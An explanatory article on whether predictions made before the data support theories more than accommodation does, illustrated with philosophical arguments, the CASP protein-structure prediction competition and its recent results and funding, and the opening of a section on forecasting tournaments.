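# Blind Prediction Competitions, Forecasting Tournaments and Preregistration as Tests of Scientific Theories

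## What does it add that a prediction came before the data?

Blind prediction competitions, forecasting tournaments and preregistration test scientific ideas by having people commit to an answer before they can see the right one. They exist because a determined theorist can fit almost any theory to results that are already known. Someone who believes that all bread is nourishing, and then learns that the bread from one French region is poisonous, can amend the claim to cover all bread except that region's. The amended claim agrees with every known fact, but it still seems "fishy", as the philosopher Eric Barnes puts it in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether that suspicion is justified.

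A theory *predicts* a result if its author fixed the theory before anyone knew the result, and *accommodates* it if the result came first. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Leibniz, Whewell and Popper all held some version of this view, while John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought it was simply mistaken. The dispute matters in practice because keeping people away from data takes time and money, which would be wasted if the order of theory and data made no difference.

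### Calling coin flips

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher (1988) describes two people who both predict that the hundredth toss of a coin will land heads. The coin looks normal and the sequence of results looks random. The first person watches 99 tosses, lists the results, and then makes the prediction. The second writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. People to whom Maher presented the case gave the first person's prediction of heads a probability of about one half, and the second person's a probability near one.

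A shorter run makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that one person in a million has a reliable method for calling coin flips (a trick coin, a confederate, some unknown physics; it doesn't matter which) and that everybody else guesses. A person with the method gets 20 flips right for certain. A guesser gets them right with probability 1/2^20, which is one in 1,048,576. So the chance of meeting someone with a method and the chance of meeting a guesser that lucky are almost the same size, and after 20 correct advance calls the method is slightly ahead:

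P(method | 20 correct calls) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 1/1,048,576) ≈ 0.51

The caller's next call is then right with probability 0.51 + 0.49 × ½, or about 76%.

Now take someone who recites the same 20 flips after watching them. A person with a reliable method would recite them perfectly, and so would a person without one. The recital therefore can't separate the two, and the chance that the reciter has a method stays where it began, at one in a million. The reciter's next call is a coin toss, and it would still be one after a recital of a thousand flips. For the caller, the figures climb like this:

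| Correct calls made in advance | Chance that the caller has a reliable method | Chance that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 25 | 97% | 98.6% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one person in a billion had a method, the chance that this caller had one would be about 0.1% after 20 correct calls, and it would take 30 to reach even odds. The calculation also assumes that nobody picked this caller out of a large crowd of guessers for having a perfect record.

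Maher's general proof has the same two steps. First, correct predictions made in advance raise the probability *r* that the method behind a theory is reliable, while fitting data that were used to build the theory does not raise *r* in the same way. Second, the probability that the theory is true is *r* + (1 − *r*)*δ*, where *δ* is the chance that a theory with this record is true if an unreliable method produced it. As long as *δ* is below 1, raising *r* raises this probability. In the coin case, *δ* is one half.

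Maher acknowledged that the result depends on its assumptions. If everyone already knows that the method is perfect, or that it is worthless, a successful prediction adds no information about the method, and the order of events makes no difference. The result can even reverse if the experimenter tosses the coin in private beforehand and lets a subject see the first 99 results only when the hundredth was heads. Being allowed to see them is then evidence for heads, so the reciter's prediction is more likely to be right.

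Harker objected to the example because coin flips are unpredictable by nature and most phenomena in science aren't, so our amazement at the caller may teach us little about science. Schindler repeats the objection in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. It seems to bear more on the size of the effect than on its direction. The numbers in the table climb so fast because a guesser's chance of success is tiny and exactly known. For a real theory, nobody can state the chance that it would have got the result right even if it were false, and that chance is often not small.

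The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how Marc Lange changed one detail of the case, making the flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. It then hardly matters whether someone called the flips in advance or watched them first, because everybody expects the pattern to continue. Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of separate claims in which the truth of some gives no reason to believe the others. When somebody correctly predicts such a list, we conclude that something we haven't noticed connects the claims. With the alternating list, we can see the connection ourselves. On this account, knowing whether the prediction came first helps people who cannot tell by looking whether a theory's claims are connected.

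### Two kinds of novelty

Unlike Maher's caller, his reciter spoke after the flips and used their results. Which of these differences makes the reciter less credible?

Popper, and later Imre Lakatos, emphasized *temporal novelty*, which evidence has if it became known only after the theorist had fixed the theory. The problem is that a theory's support then depends on when somebody happened to make an observation. Astronomers knew about the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. In the usual telling, he did not use the drift to build the theory, but the theory still gave the right figure. It would be odd to say the drift supports the theory less because astronomers had already observed it.

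Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973 that a fact's novelty should depend on its role in building the theory, and John Worrall developed the idea over the following decades. Evidence has *use-novelty* if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Mercury's orbit is use-novel for Einstein's theory, although astronomers had measured it beforehand. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this distinction clearly preferable to the temporal one, because any benefit of predicting a result also exists when the result was already known but played no role in building the theory. Many philosophers have also come to use the word "prediction" in this sense, so they say that Einstein "predicted" Mercury's orbit.

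*Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, an earlier paper by Schindler, points out that Worrall's writings contain two versions of the idea. In the first, what matters is whether the theorist actually used the evidence. In the second, it is whether the theorist *needed* the evidence, that is, whether the theory has a free parameter, a number it leaves open and that somebody must set by looking at this evidence.

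Worrall's favourite illustration is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of any particular lamp's light. An experimenter shines sodium light through two slits, measures the spacing of the bright and dark fringes, and calculates the wavelength from it. The fringes then fit the theory almost inevitably, because the experimenter used them to set the wavelength. Worrall says that they support the specific version of the theory, with that wavelength, only if there are independent grounds for the wave theory in general. If the experimenter then uses that wavelength to derive the pattern for a single slit, nothing remains to adjust, and a match supports the general theory too.

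Counting free parameters appeals to anyone who dislikes guessing at a theorist's thoughts, because it requires only the theory. But the theory must be stated in mathematics clear enough to show which parameters are free, and Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, object that theories often lack such clarity.

### The case against predictivism

Mill thought successful predictions "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should give them weight. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believe in it. Somebody who proposes a hypothesis before the data usually has a reason for it, while somebody who fits a hypothesis to the data may have no reason except the fit. The first hypothesis is better supported, but the support comes from the earlier reason. If the hypothesis was merely a guess,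 coming first adds no support.

A related argument, common in the later literature, is that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on what the theory claims and what the evidence is, and neither depends on which came first. Barnes uses the term *biographicalism* for the position predictivists seem to end up in, that a scientist assessing a theory has to study the life of the person who thought of it. Scientists rarely have such information, and it seems like the wrong kind of thing to want. Syrjänen (2022) observes in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that predictivism is also hard to reconcile with the rule that one should use all the evidence one has, because it seems to give theorists credit for not knowing things.

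Maher accepts the premise of the logical argument but replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the fact that the theorist got the result right before seeing it can itself be added to the evidence. Keynes was right that a known guess gains nothing from having come first, and in Maher's formula the order of events makes no difference when *r* is zero. But an onlooker seldom knows whether a theory was a guess, and in the coin case the twenty correct advance predictions are evidence that it wasn't.

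Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, argued against a more extreme claim, that a theory gets no support at all from evidence its author built it to fit. He imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Suppose a statistician draws 1,000 tickets, returning each one before the next draw, and 620 are black. The statistician then proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well even though it was built from them, because ranges calculated this way contain the true proportion about 95 times in 100.

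Deborah Mayo identified the error in the extreme view. Its defenders say that a theory built to fit the data will fit "no matter what". This could mean that the theory will fit whatever the data are, or that it will fit whether or not it is true. Only the second would make the test uninformative. When a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores, the result will match the scores whatever they are, but a false average would not match them.

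Fitting the data does no harm with the urn but great harm with the coin, for two reasons. First, everyone already trusts the statistician's method, which is one of the situations that Maher's proof excludes. Second, the statistician used 1,000 draws to estimate one number, while the reciter used 20 flips to fill in 20 entries on a list, which left no flips to test the list.

Howson's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose two rival theories each start with a probability of 20%. The first entails a certain result without adjustment. The second has a parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. Once the result is known, the second theorist sets the parameter to that value. The adjusted theory now fits the result as well as its rival does, but that version started with a probability of only 2%, so the rival is ten times as probable. Howson would attribute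 this advantage to the rival's lack of an adjustable parameter, though people will credit its successful prediction. On his view, anyone who can see the parameter doesn't need to ask whether the theorists knew the result beforehand.

Most philosophers who still defend predictivism have conceded this point to him. They hold *weak predictivism*, the view that a successful prediction matters as a sign of some other merit in the theory. For Maher, that merit is a reliable method behind the theory, and for Lange it is the theory's inner unity. *Strong predictivism*, the view that making the prediction before the data is a merit in itself, has few supporters because nobody has given a convincing account of what that merit would consist in.

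Working scientists are divided too. Schindler asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science whether a theory is better supported by new phenomena that it correctly predicts or by known phenomena that it explains. New phenomena were the choice of 54.7% of the natural scientists and the same share of the philosophers, but only 36.4% of the social scientists. Another 42.5% of the social scientists said that the two count equally. He recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and heads of department. An opinion poll can't settle who is right, but this one does show that the preference for new phenomena is far from universal in science.

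### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered the most concrete account of what a successful prediction might indicate. They argued that it can be a sign that the theorist avoided *overfitting*. Measurements contain errors, so a theorist who insists on matching every measurement exactly also matches the errors, which will be different next time.

A student hangs weights of one, two, three, four and five kilograms from a spring that stretches 2 centimetres per kilogram. The student's ruler is unsteady, so each measurement of the stretch can be off by up to half a centimetre. The student fits a straight line and a fourth-degree curve to the readings. The curve has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all five points.

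| Weight (kg) | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line | Fourth-degree curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 6 | not yet measured | 12.0 | 24.3 |

The curve fits the first five rows perfectly, while the line is slightly off on each. At six kilograms the line gives 12.0 centimetres, which is correct, and the curve gives more than twice that. A reader who judged the formulas only by how closely they fit the first five rows would choose the wrong one.

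The student can catch the problem without waiting for the sixth weight by using the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical formula that estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the family's best curve gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the student's typical error is half a centimetre, moving from the line to the curve raises the first term by about 1.4 but adds three parameters, so the curve scores about 1.6 lower than the line.

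Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. They compare two invented scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start and builds her theory to fit it. Penny deserves no extra credit if the two arrive at the same theory, or if outsiders can read both theories and score each one. But if outsiders don't know what the theories are or how the two women reached them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit, while Annie's close fit is no reason to think that Annie didn't.

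Douglas and Magnus give several reasons why judges can't always rely on the formula and ignore when a prediction was made. The criterion rests on assumptions that it can't be used to check. Its result also depends on how curves are sorted into families, so a theorist can make a complicated curve look simple by treating all but one of its coefficients as fixed from the start. And the criterion requires a count of free parameters, which is possible for curves fitted to measurements, but nobody knows how to count them for Newtonian mechanics as a whole, let alone for a theory stated in words.

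In recent machine learning, models with enormous numbers of parameters sometimes fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting (2021)* connects this finding with the debate over accommodation. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that a theory is bad, and a low parameter count is a less dependable guarantee of a good one than it used to seem. Hanging six kilograms on the spring and checking the prediction is still as strong a test as before.

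### Why institutions check dates

If Zahar and Worrall are right, a judge should be impressed by use-novel evidence. But use-novelty depends on how a theorist worked, including what they had read, what they half remembered, and which drafts they dropped after looking at the numbers. No outsider can inspect that, and the theorist may not know either, since someone who has seen a result can shape a theory towards it without meaning to. By contrast, anyone can check whether a document existed before a result did, and nobody can have used a result that did not yet exist. Douglas and Magnus conclude that temporal novelty is useful because it assures us of use-novelty when we can't assess use-novelty directly. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* makes the same point against Worrall, arguing that by his own standard, evidence that arrived after the theory is the best there is.

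Time order is an imperfect public proxy for use-novelty. It excludes good evidence such as Mercury's orbit, which was known before general relativity but probably not used to build it. An institution that requires the prediction to come first accepts this loss so that it doesn't have to rely on theorists' accounts of their own thinking. The famous cases cited for predictivism, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919, persuade partly because nobody has to ask what data the theorist had seen.

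Relying on a proxy can also lead us to accept bad evidence. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers data, adjusts her theory to fit, announces a "prediction" and then runs the experiment again in public. Her prediction is on record before the public experiment, but the match is no better evidence than the reciter's list of flips. The date of a prediction matters only if the predictor could not have learned the answer before then.

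Dellsén adds a worry that predictivists had mostly passed over. A scientist who has staked a reputation on a prediction has a motive to make the data come out right, by fraud or by wishful measurement. One who is going to fit the theory to the data afterwards has no such motive, since any data will do. Accommodated data are therefore somewhat more trustworthy, other things being equal. The effect on the theory follows from a standard rule for reasoning with uncertain data:

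P(theory) = P(theory | data accurate) × P(data accurate) + P(theory | data inaccurate) × P(data inaccurate)

Suppose, for illustration, that a theory has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they aren't. A reader who is 98% sure of the data should then give the theory 79%, and one who is 90% sure should give it 75%. The risk of inaccurate data is real. In a meta-analysis that Dellsén cites, 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. He doesn't deny that prediction also has advantages, and he thinks there is usually no obvious way to tell whether they outweigh this risk. Test designers can reduce the risk by making sure that the people who make the predictions don't help produce the data.

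Syrjänen is more skeptical, concluding that novel predictions give modest advantages at best, under very limited circumstances, and that more accommodated data can often make up the difference. This may well be right about science in general, because scientists can usually read each other's theories, count at least some of the adjustable parameters and argue about the rest. The advantage of prediction should be largest where judges can do little of this, because the theory is too obscure or the theorist's working is too private. Hiding the answer from the theorist is most likely to be worth the effort in those cases.

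The designs differ a good deal in their details, but they share four steps:

1. The predictor commits to a prediction, in a dated form that nobody can alter later.
2. The answer stays hidden from the predictor until then, either because someone is keeping it back or because it doesn't exist yet.
3. Someone reveals the answer, whether or not it suits the predictor.
4. Judges score the prediction against the answer by a rule that they fixed in advance.

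The last step, agreeing on the scoring, is easy to overlook. Getting 12 coin flips out of 20 right is unremarkable, but without agreed scoring the caller can point to a good stretch in the middle and dismiss the early calls as practice. A theorist with a loosely worded prediction can likewise decide after seeing the data which results count.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a competition held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have determined, or will soon determine, but have not released. In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to possible future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect or see the data. It is the only one of the three in which the person who makes the prediction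 usually also produces the data.

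## How does the protein-structure competition CASP keep predictors blind, and what has it shown?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a specific three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that the order of the amino acids fully specifies the shape, but that for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from it. Reading the sequence is quick and cheap, but finding the structure by experiment can take months or years. Biologists scatter X-rays off crystals of the protein, photograph frozen copies of it with an electron microscope, or probe it with magnetic fields (a method called NMR). They then deposit the atoms' coordinates in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

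Before CASP, programmers usually tested their prediction programs on structures already in the archive. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* warns that this practice can bias predictions toward the known results even when researchers are careful. A programmer who tries thirty settings and keeps the one that best reproduces a known protein has fitted the program to that protein. John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues began CASP in 1994 to test programs on structures that the programmers could not have seen.

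### One target's path through a round

In the spring of 2026, a laboratory that has nearly finished working out a protein's structure can offer the protein to CASP through a web form, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the archive. CASP requires the laboratory to keep the structure out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the predictions are in.

The organisers then publish the sequence. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers, which are programs that return a model without human help, have 72 hours for most of their targets. Groups with human experts usually get two weeks.

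Many proteins work as complexes of several chains. The organisers first release these targets without saying how many copies of each chain the complex contains, so predictors have to work that out, and later release them again with the numbers. When CASP first withheld this information, in 2024, many groups found the right numbers for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes.

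The laboratory has to hand over its data by 1 September. A different team of independent assessors for each category compares the models with the experimental structure, without knowing who submitted which model. CASP bars assessors from competing in the part they judge and tells participants not to contact assessors directly. Each group must describe its method in an abstract to have its results recognised by the assessors or to have a chance to speak at the conference. CASP publishes all the predictions and scores online.

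The laboratory has no stake in any of the models, so it has little of the motive to bend the data that worried Dellsén.

### Five models, one of them first

A team may submit up to five models of each target and designates one as its first. At one point in the 2026 season, CASP had received 25,945 models, of which 5,668 were first models.

The limit matters for the same reason it would with the coin caller. Someone who hands in five different lists of 20 flips is five times as likely to get one entirely right as someone who hands in one. Someone who hands in a million different lists has about a 95% chance of getting one right just by guessing.

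Designating one of five models as the first tests whether predictors can recognize their best work. A biologist who needs a prediction usually has no experimental structure to check it against, so an excellent model is of limited use if the predictor can't tell it from the other four. Predictors are often poor at this. In 2024 the MULTICOM teams and the Kiharalab team led the competition on protein complexes when the assessors counted each team's best model, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that their lead was smaller on first models alone.

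*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, describes a larger test of the same skill. One group generated about 8,040 models per target, and others tried to pick out the most accurate. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the single-protein models chosen by the best independent methods typically scored about 0.05 below the best available. Choosing by the confidence estimates that the program AlphaFold 2 attaches to its own models left a gap of only about 0.02.

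The CASP organisers' graphs of progress show the best model that any group submitted for each target. About a hundred groups submit up to five models each, so the best model may be chosen from several hundred, and in most rounds no single program does as well.

### Scoring a model

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from where it should be. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the score as an average over four distances, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre:

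GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If a model has 60% of them within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

Root-mean-square error is a more familiar measure, but a few badly placed amino acids can inflate it. If a model of a 100-amino-acid protein places 95 perfectly but puts the last five, a floppy tail, 30 Å from their correct positions, the root-mean-square error with the 95 lined up is 6.7 Å. That looks like a failure, but the model's GDT_TS is 95.

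According to the overview of the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), a random model scores between 20 and 30, a score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and a score above about 75 means many of the details are too.

Scores near 100 are almost impossible because the experimental structures contain errors too. The organisers consider a model that scores about 90 to be as good as an experimental structure.

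### From slow progress to AlphaFold

Predictions improved rapidly over the first few rounds from a very low start, but progress then slowed for years. Predictors did fairly well when the archive held a *template*, the known structure of a related protein that they could adapt. Their accuracy fell sharply when there was no template, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes difficult proteins as intractable until 2016.

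The first sign of change came in a side competition to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Predictors compared many related proteins to find amino acids that tend to vary together. Touching pairs often do, because when a mutation changes one amino acid, a matching change in the other often keeps the protein working. But if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together, even when they are far apart. For many years, only about 20% of the contacts that predictors were most confident about were real. Statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once raised the figure to 47% in 2016, and deep neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018.

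DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. Senior, Evans and colleagues explain in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that its network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, which carry more information than a list of contacts, and that these distances guided the folding of the model. AlphaFold had the most accurate results overall. The best models that year scored above 60 even on the hardest targets, so the fold was usually right. Several other groups also improved a great deal that year.

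AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best models scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets. The trend line fell only from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. Another group beat AlphaFold 2 on four targets. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* compares the entrants by summing their z-scores, which measure how far above average a group scored on each target. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the runner-up's was 92.1.

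Some of the remaining disagreements may have come from the experiments rather than the predictions. Predictions for one NMR target scored very low, but the best models agreed better with the raw measurements than the official structure did. In seven other targets, an assessor examined 105 amino acids where good models differed from the experiment. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position.

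The 2020 round also contradicted the widely held belief that statistical methods could get a model roughly right, but only simulating the forces between atoms could make it accurate. CASP had added a category for *refinement* in 2008 on that assumption. AlphaFold 2 produced accurate models directly, and no refined model came close to matching them. The organisers concluded that the assumption was probably wrong and dropped the category from the next round. This result is about what prediction requires, and it doesn't show whether a program that gets structures right is also a theory of how proteins fold.

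By 2022 most of the best groups were building on AlphaFold 2, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found that none of them stood out. The large gains that year were in predicting protein complexes, where groups had adapted the same technology. That year's joint competition on complexes had 37 targets, and *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports on 21,941 models of them.

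### The plateau in 2024

In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 models. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that the groups had not missed the fold of any protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit). Accuracy on single proteins had barely changed since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mostly to experimental limits, which prevent models of most proteins from matching the measured structures any more closely. Large proteins are still a weakness. The best model scored below 90 on 21 of the assessed units, 18 of which came from targets with at least 500 amino acids.

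Results on the other tasks were much more mixed.

| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein | No fold missed; median GDT_TS of the best models above 90 |
| Shape of a protein complex | Leading groups very accurate on slightly more than half of the targets |
| Shape of an RNA molecule | Generally poor unless a related structure was known |
| Where a small molecule sits on a protein | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3 |
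| How strongly the small molecule binds | About 71% of pairs ranked in the right order, against 50% for guessing |
| Several shapes of one molecule | Previously unknown shapes predicted accurately for 1 target in 10 |

The figure for binding strength is converted from the reported rank correlation, a Kendall's τ of 0.42. Giving predictors the experimental structures did not improve that correlation. So knowing how a drug molecule sits on its protein did not help them predict how tightly it would bind, which is often what a drug designer wants to know.

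The evolutionary approach works poorly for antibodies because an antibody and the molecule it attacks have no long shared history of matching mutations for a program to use. The preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* counts more than 30% of that year's complexes, particularly antibody targets, as very hard, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these hard complexes correctly. One team did better on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based way of fitting two proteins together, but still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

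### CASP17

The organisers focused the 2026 round on these failures and added a category for antibodies and other immune complexes. They advised laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can already model well is probably not worth submitting. During the season, 269 groups registered and the organisers released 35 RNA targets. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the results of a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team took first place for single proteins, immune complexes, complexes overall, and predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. It also ranked first among automatic servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side, gathers extra evolutionary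 information, and then chooses among the candidate structures.

The news came from the supercomputer centre, which is half of the winning team. Mao and Yang give the team's places but not its accuracy scores. In 2024 a group could have ranked first on the hardest complexes while getting most of them wrong, so these placings don't show whether anyone can now predict antibody complexes dependably. The winning system's design fits the pattern of 2024, when the groups that beat plain AlphaFold mostly did so by preparing the inputs more carefully, generating more candidates and choosing better among them.

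### What the hidden answers revealed about RNA

RNA, like protein, is a chain that folds. After AlphaFold 2, several deep-learning systems appeared for RNA. CASP's organisers reject some people's claim that predicting RNA structure is now a solved problem. In CASP's 2024 round and a later contest on the website Kaggle, the new systems usually did no better than older methods, and both kinds failed badly on RNAs that did not resemble anything in the archive.

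Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, scored the predictions of 65 groups. None of the models of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The three best groups all relied on human experts. When the assessors sorted 36 targets by how well the groups did, the targets fell into two clusters of 18, and the clusters matched the contents of the archive almost exactly:

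| | Similar structure already in the archive | No similar structure |
|---|---|---|
| Groups generally did well | 17 | 1 |
| Groups did poorly | 2 | 16 |

Groups did well on 17 of the 19 targets with a known relative, but on only 1 of the 17 without one. That one target was an RNA for which biologists had collected many related sequences and a good deal of experimental evidence about its function.

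A developer could honestly believe that the problem was solved after testing a program on structures from the same archive it learned from. Unless the developer removes relatives of the training structures, many test cases will resemble ones the program has already seen, and the average score will be closer to 89% than to 6%. CASP's organisers think the weakness is mainly due to a shortage of examples to learn from, since the archive gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

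For one target, a short piece of DNA that binds dopamine, the groups made the same mistake as the published literature. Researchers had already proposed how its bases pair up, but the experimental structure differed from their proposals and from every model the groups submitted. A test based on the published proposals would have rewarded the wrong answer.

A blind test shows how well a method handles unfamiliar cases only if some of the hidden cases are unfamiliar. The structures of the 19 RNAs with known relatives were hidden too, but the groups did well on most of them by adapting structures that anyone could download. The same caution applies to the good results for small molecules in 2024. Drug companies supplied secret structures, but the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already held pieces of many of the molecules.

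### What the competition depends on

Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over CASP's first sixteen rounds. They were going to solve those structures anyway, so CASP doesn't pay for the experiments and only asks the laboratories to keep the structures secret for a while. In return, it invites them to co-author papers in the journal issue about the round. As predictors improve, fewer proteins are hard enough to be informative, and CASP's organisers say good targets have become harder to obtain.

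Secrecy also depends partly on the predictors' honesty. In 2024 one group told the assessors that it had experimental data on an RNA target, which they might never have learned otherwise. The assessors left the group's predictions for that target out of the ranking.

The experimental structures used as answers must also be independent of the predictions, which is getting harder to guarantee because experimenters now use predicted structures to help interpret their data. In 2024 an assessor compared the predicted models with the raw microscope images and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental structures. This is good for biology, but if laboratories rely on AlphaFold to produce the answers, a high score for AlphaFold will be somewhat weaker evidence of its accuracy.

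Everyone can accept GDT_TS as the measure of success for a protein with one stable shape, but it is much less clear how to score a molecule that moves between several. In 2024 the closest model of one RNA lay between its two observed shapes, and the organisers could not tell whether it was wrong or showed a real intermediate that nobody had yet seen. Standards differ even for small molecules bound to proteins. Modellers usually count an error under 2.5 Å as a success, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist choosing what to make next would want an error of no more than 1 Å. AlphaFold 3's typical error is well under 2.5 Å but slightly over 1 Å.

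CASP also doesn't fully meet the requirement that judges fix the scoring rule in advance. Assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new ones after seeing the models. This does limited harm because the assessors don't know whose model is whose, they also apply the old criteria where they can, and anybody can download the models and score them differently. When Kretsch and colleagues checked their ranking under other formulas, the top group and the top five stayed the same.

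Independent experts assess the predictions in CASP. The job takes a lot of work, and the best candidates for it often want to compete. Two separate teams assess the results for RNA and for protein complexes, which also provides a check on the assessors.

CASP is cheap compared with the experiments it relies on, but it nearly closed in 2025. In *CASP17?*, boboviz (2025), a user of the Rosetta@home message board, copied out press reports of what happened. The organisers had asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to renew an $800,000 grant and had received no assurance about the future. Emergency funds from the University of California, Davis, were due to run out on 8 August, and the university told the two researchers who run the programme that their jobs would end. Later in July, Moult told the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift, of an undisclosed amount,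 to support CASP for about a year. CASP's website still lists an NIH institute as its sponsor.

The gift kept the competition going, but it meant that the most successful entrant in CASP's history was paying for the test. John Jumper of Google DeepMind also sits on the scientific advisory board. Hiding the names on the models from assessors protects fairly well against favouritism in the scores, but less well against a sponsor's influence on which categories CASP creates or drops. The 2026 categories, however, concentrated on the tasks where AlphaFold does badly.

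### Similar competitions in other fields

CAPRI, a similar competition that began in 2002, tests predictions of how pairs and groups of proteins fit together, whereas CASP at first covered single proteins. The two have run joint rounds since 2014, and CAPRI's *Round 65* was the seventh joint round, held as part of the 2026 season. RNA-Puzzles tests predictions of RNA structures. In the SAMPL challenges, computational chemists predict measured properties of small molecules, such as how strongly one molecule binds another or how a compound divides between water and an oily liquid.

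In the crystal-structure blind tests, entrants are given the chemical diagram of a small molecule and predict how copies of it will pack together in a crystal. This matters to drug companies because the same drug can crystallise in more than one form, and the forms may dissolve at different rates. Seven of these tests have been held. *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) evaluates newer methods using the submissions and experimental structures for 28 compounds from the tests. This is convenient, but the evaluation is not blind because the structures are already known.

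All of these competitions work in fields where researchers were going to measure the answers anyway and could wait a few months to publish them. The answers are also precise enough for a computer to compare with predictions, and numerous enough that one lucky guess doesn't decide the result. Such competitions can still be short-lived. D3R, which ran similar tests on drug-like molecules for some years, is no longer active, and CASP has taken over part of its work.

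## What do forecasting tournaments measure, and how far do they reach?

CASP's organisers have to persuade laboratories to keep finished structures secret, but the answers in a forecasting tournament don't exist yet, so nobody has to hide them. Organisers can therefore ask about wars, elections, prices or anything else that people can check later, as long as everyone is willing to wait.

### From question to score

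A usable tournament question specifies an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report at least 10,000 H5 bird flu cases in the country before 1 January 2026. "Will bird flu get worse?" would not be usable, because people could still argue about the answer afterwards. Forecasters call the settling of a question its *resolution*.

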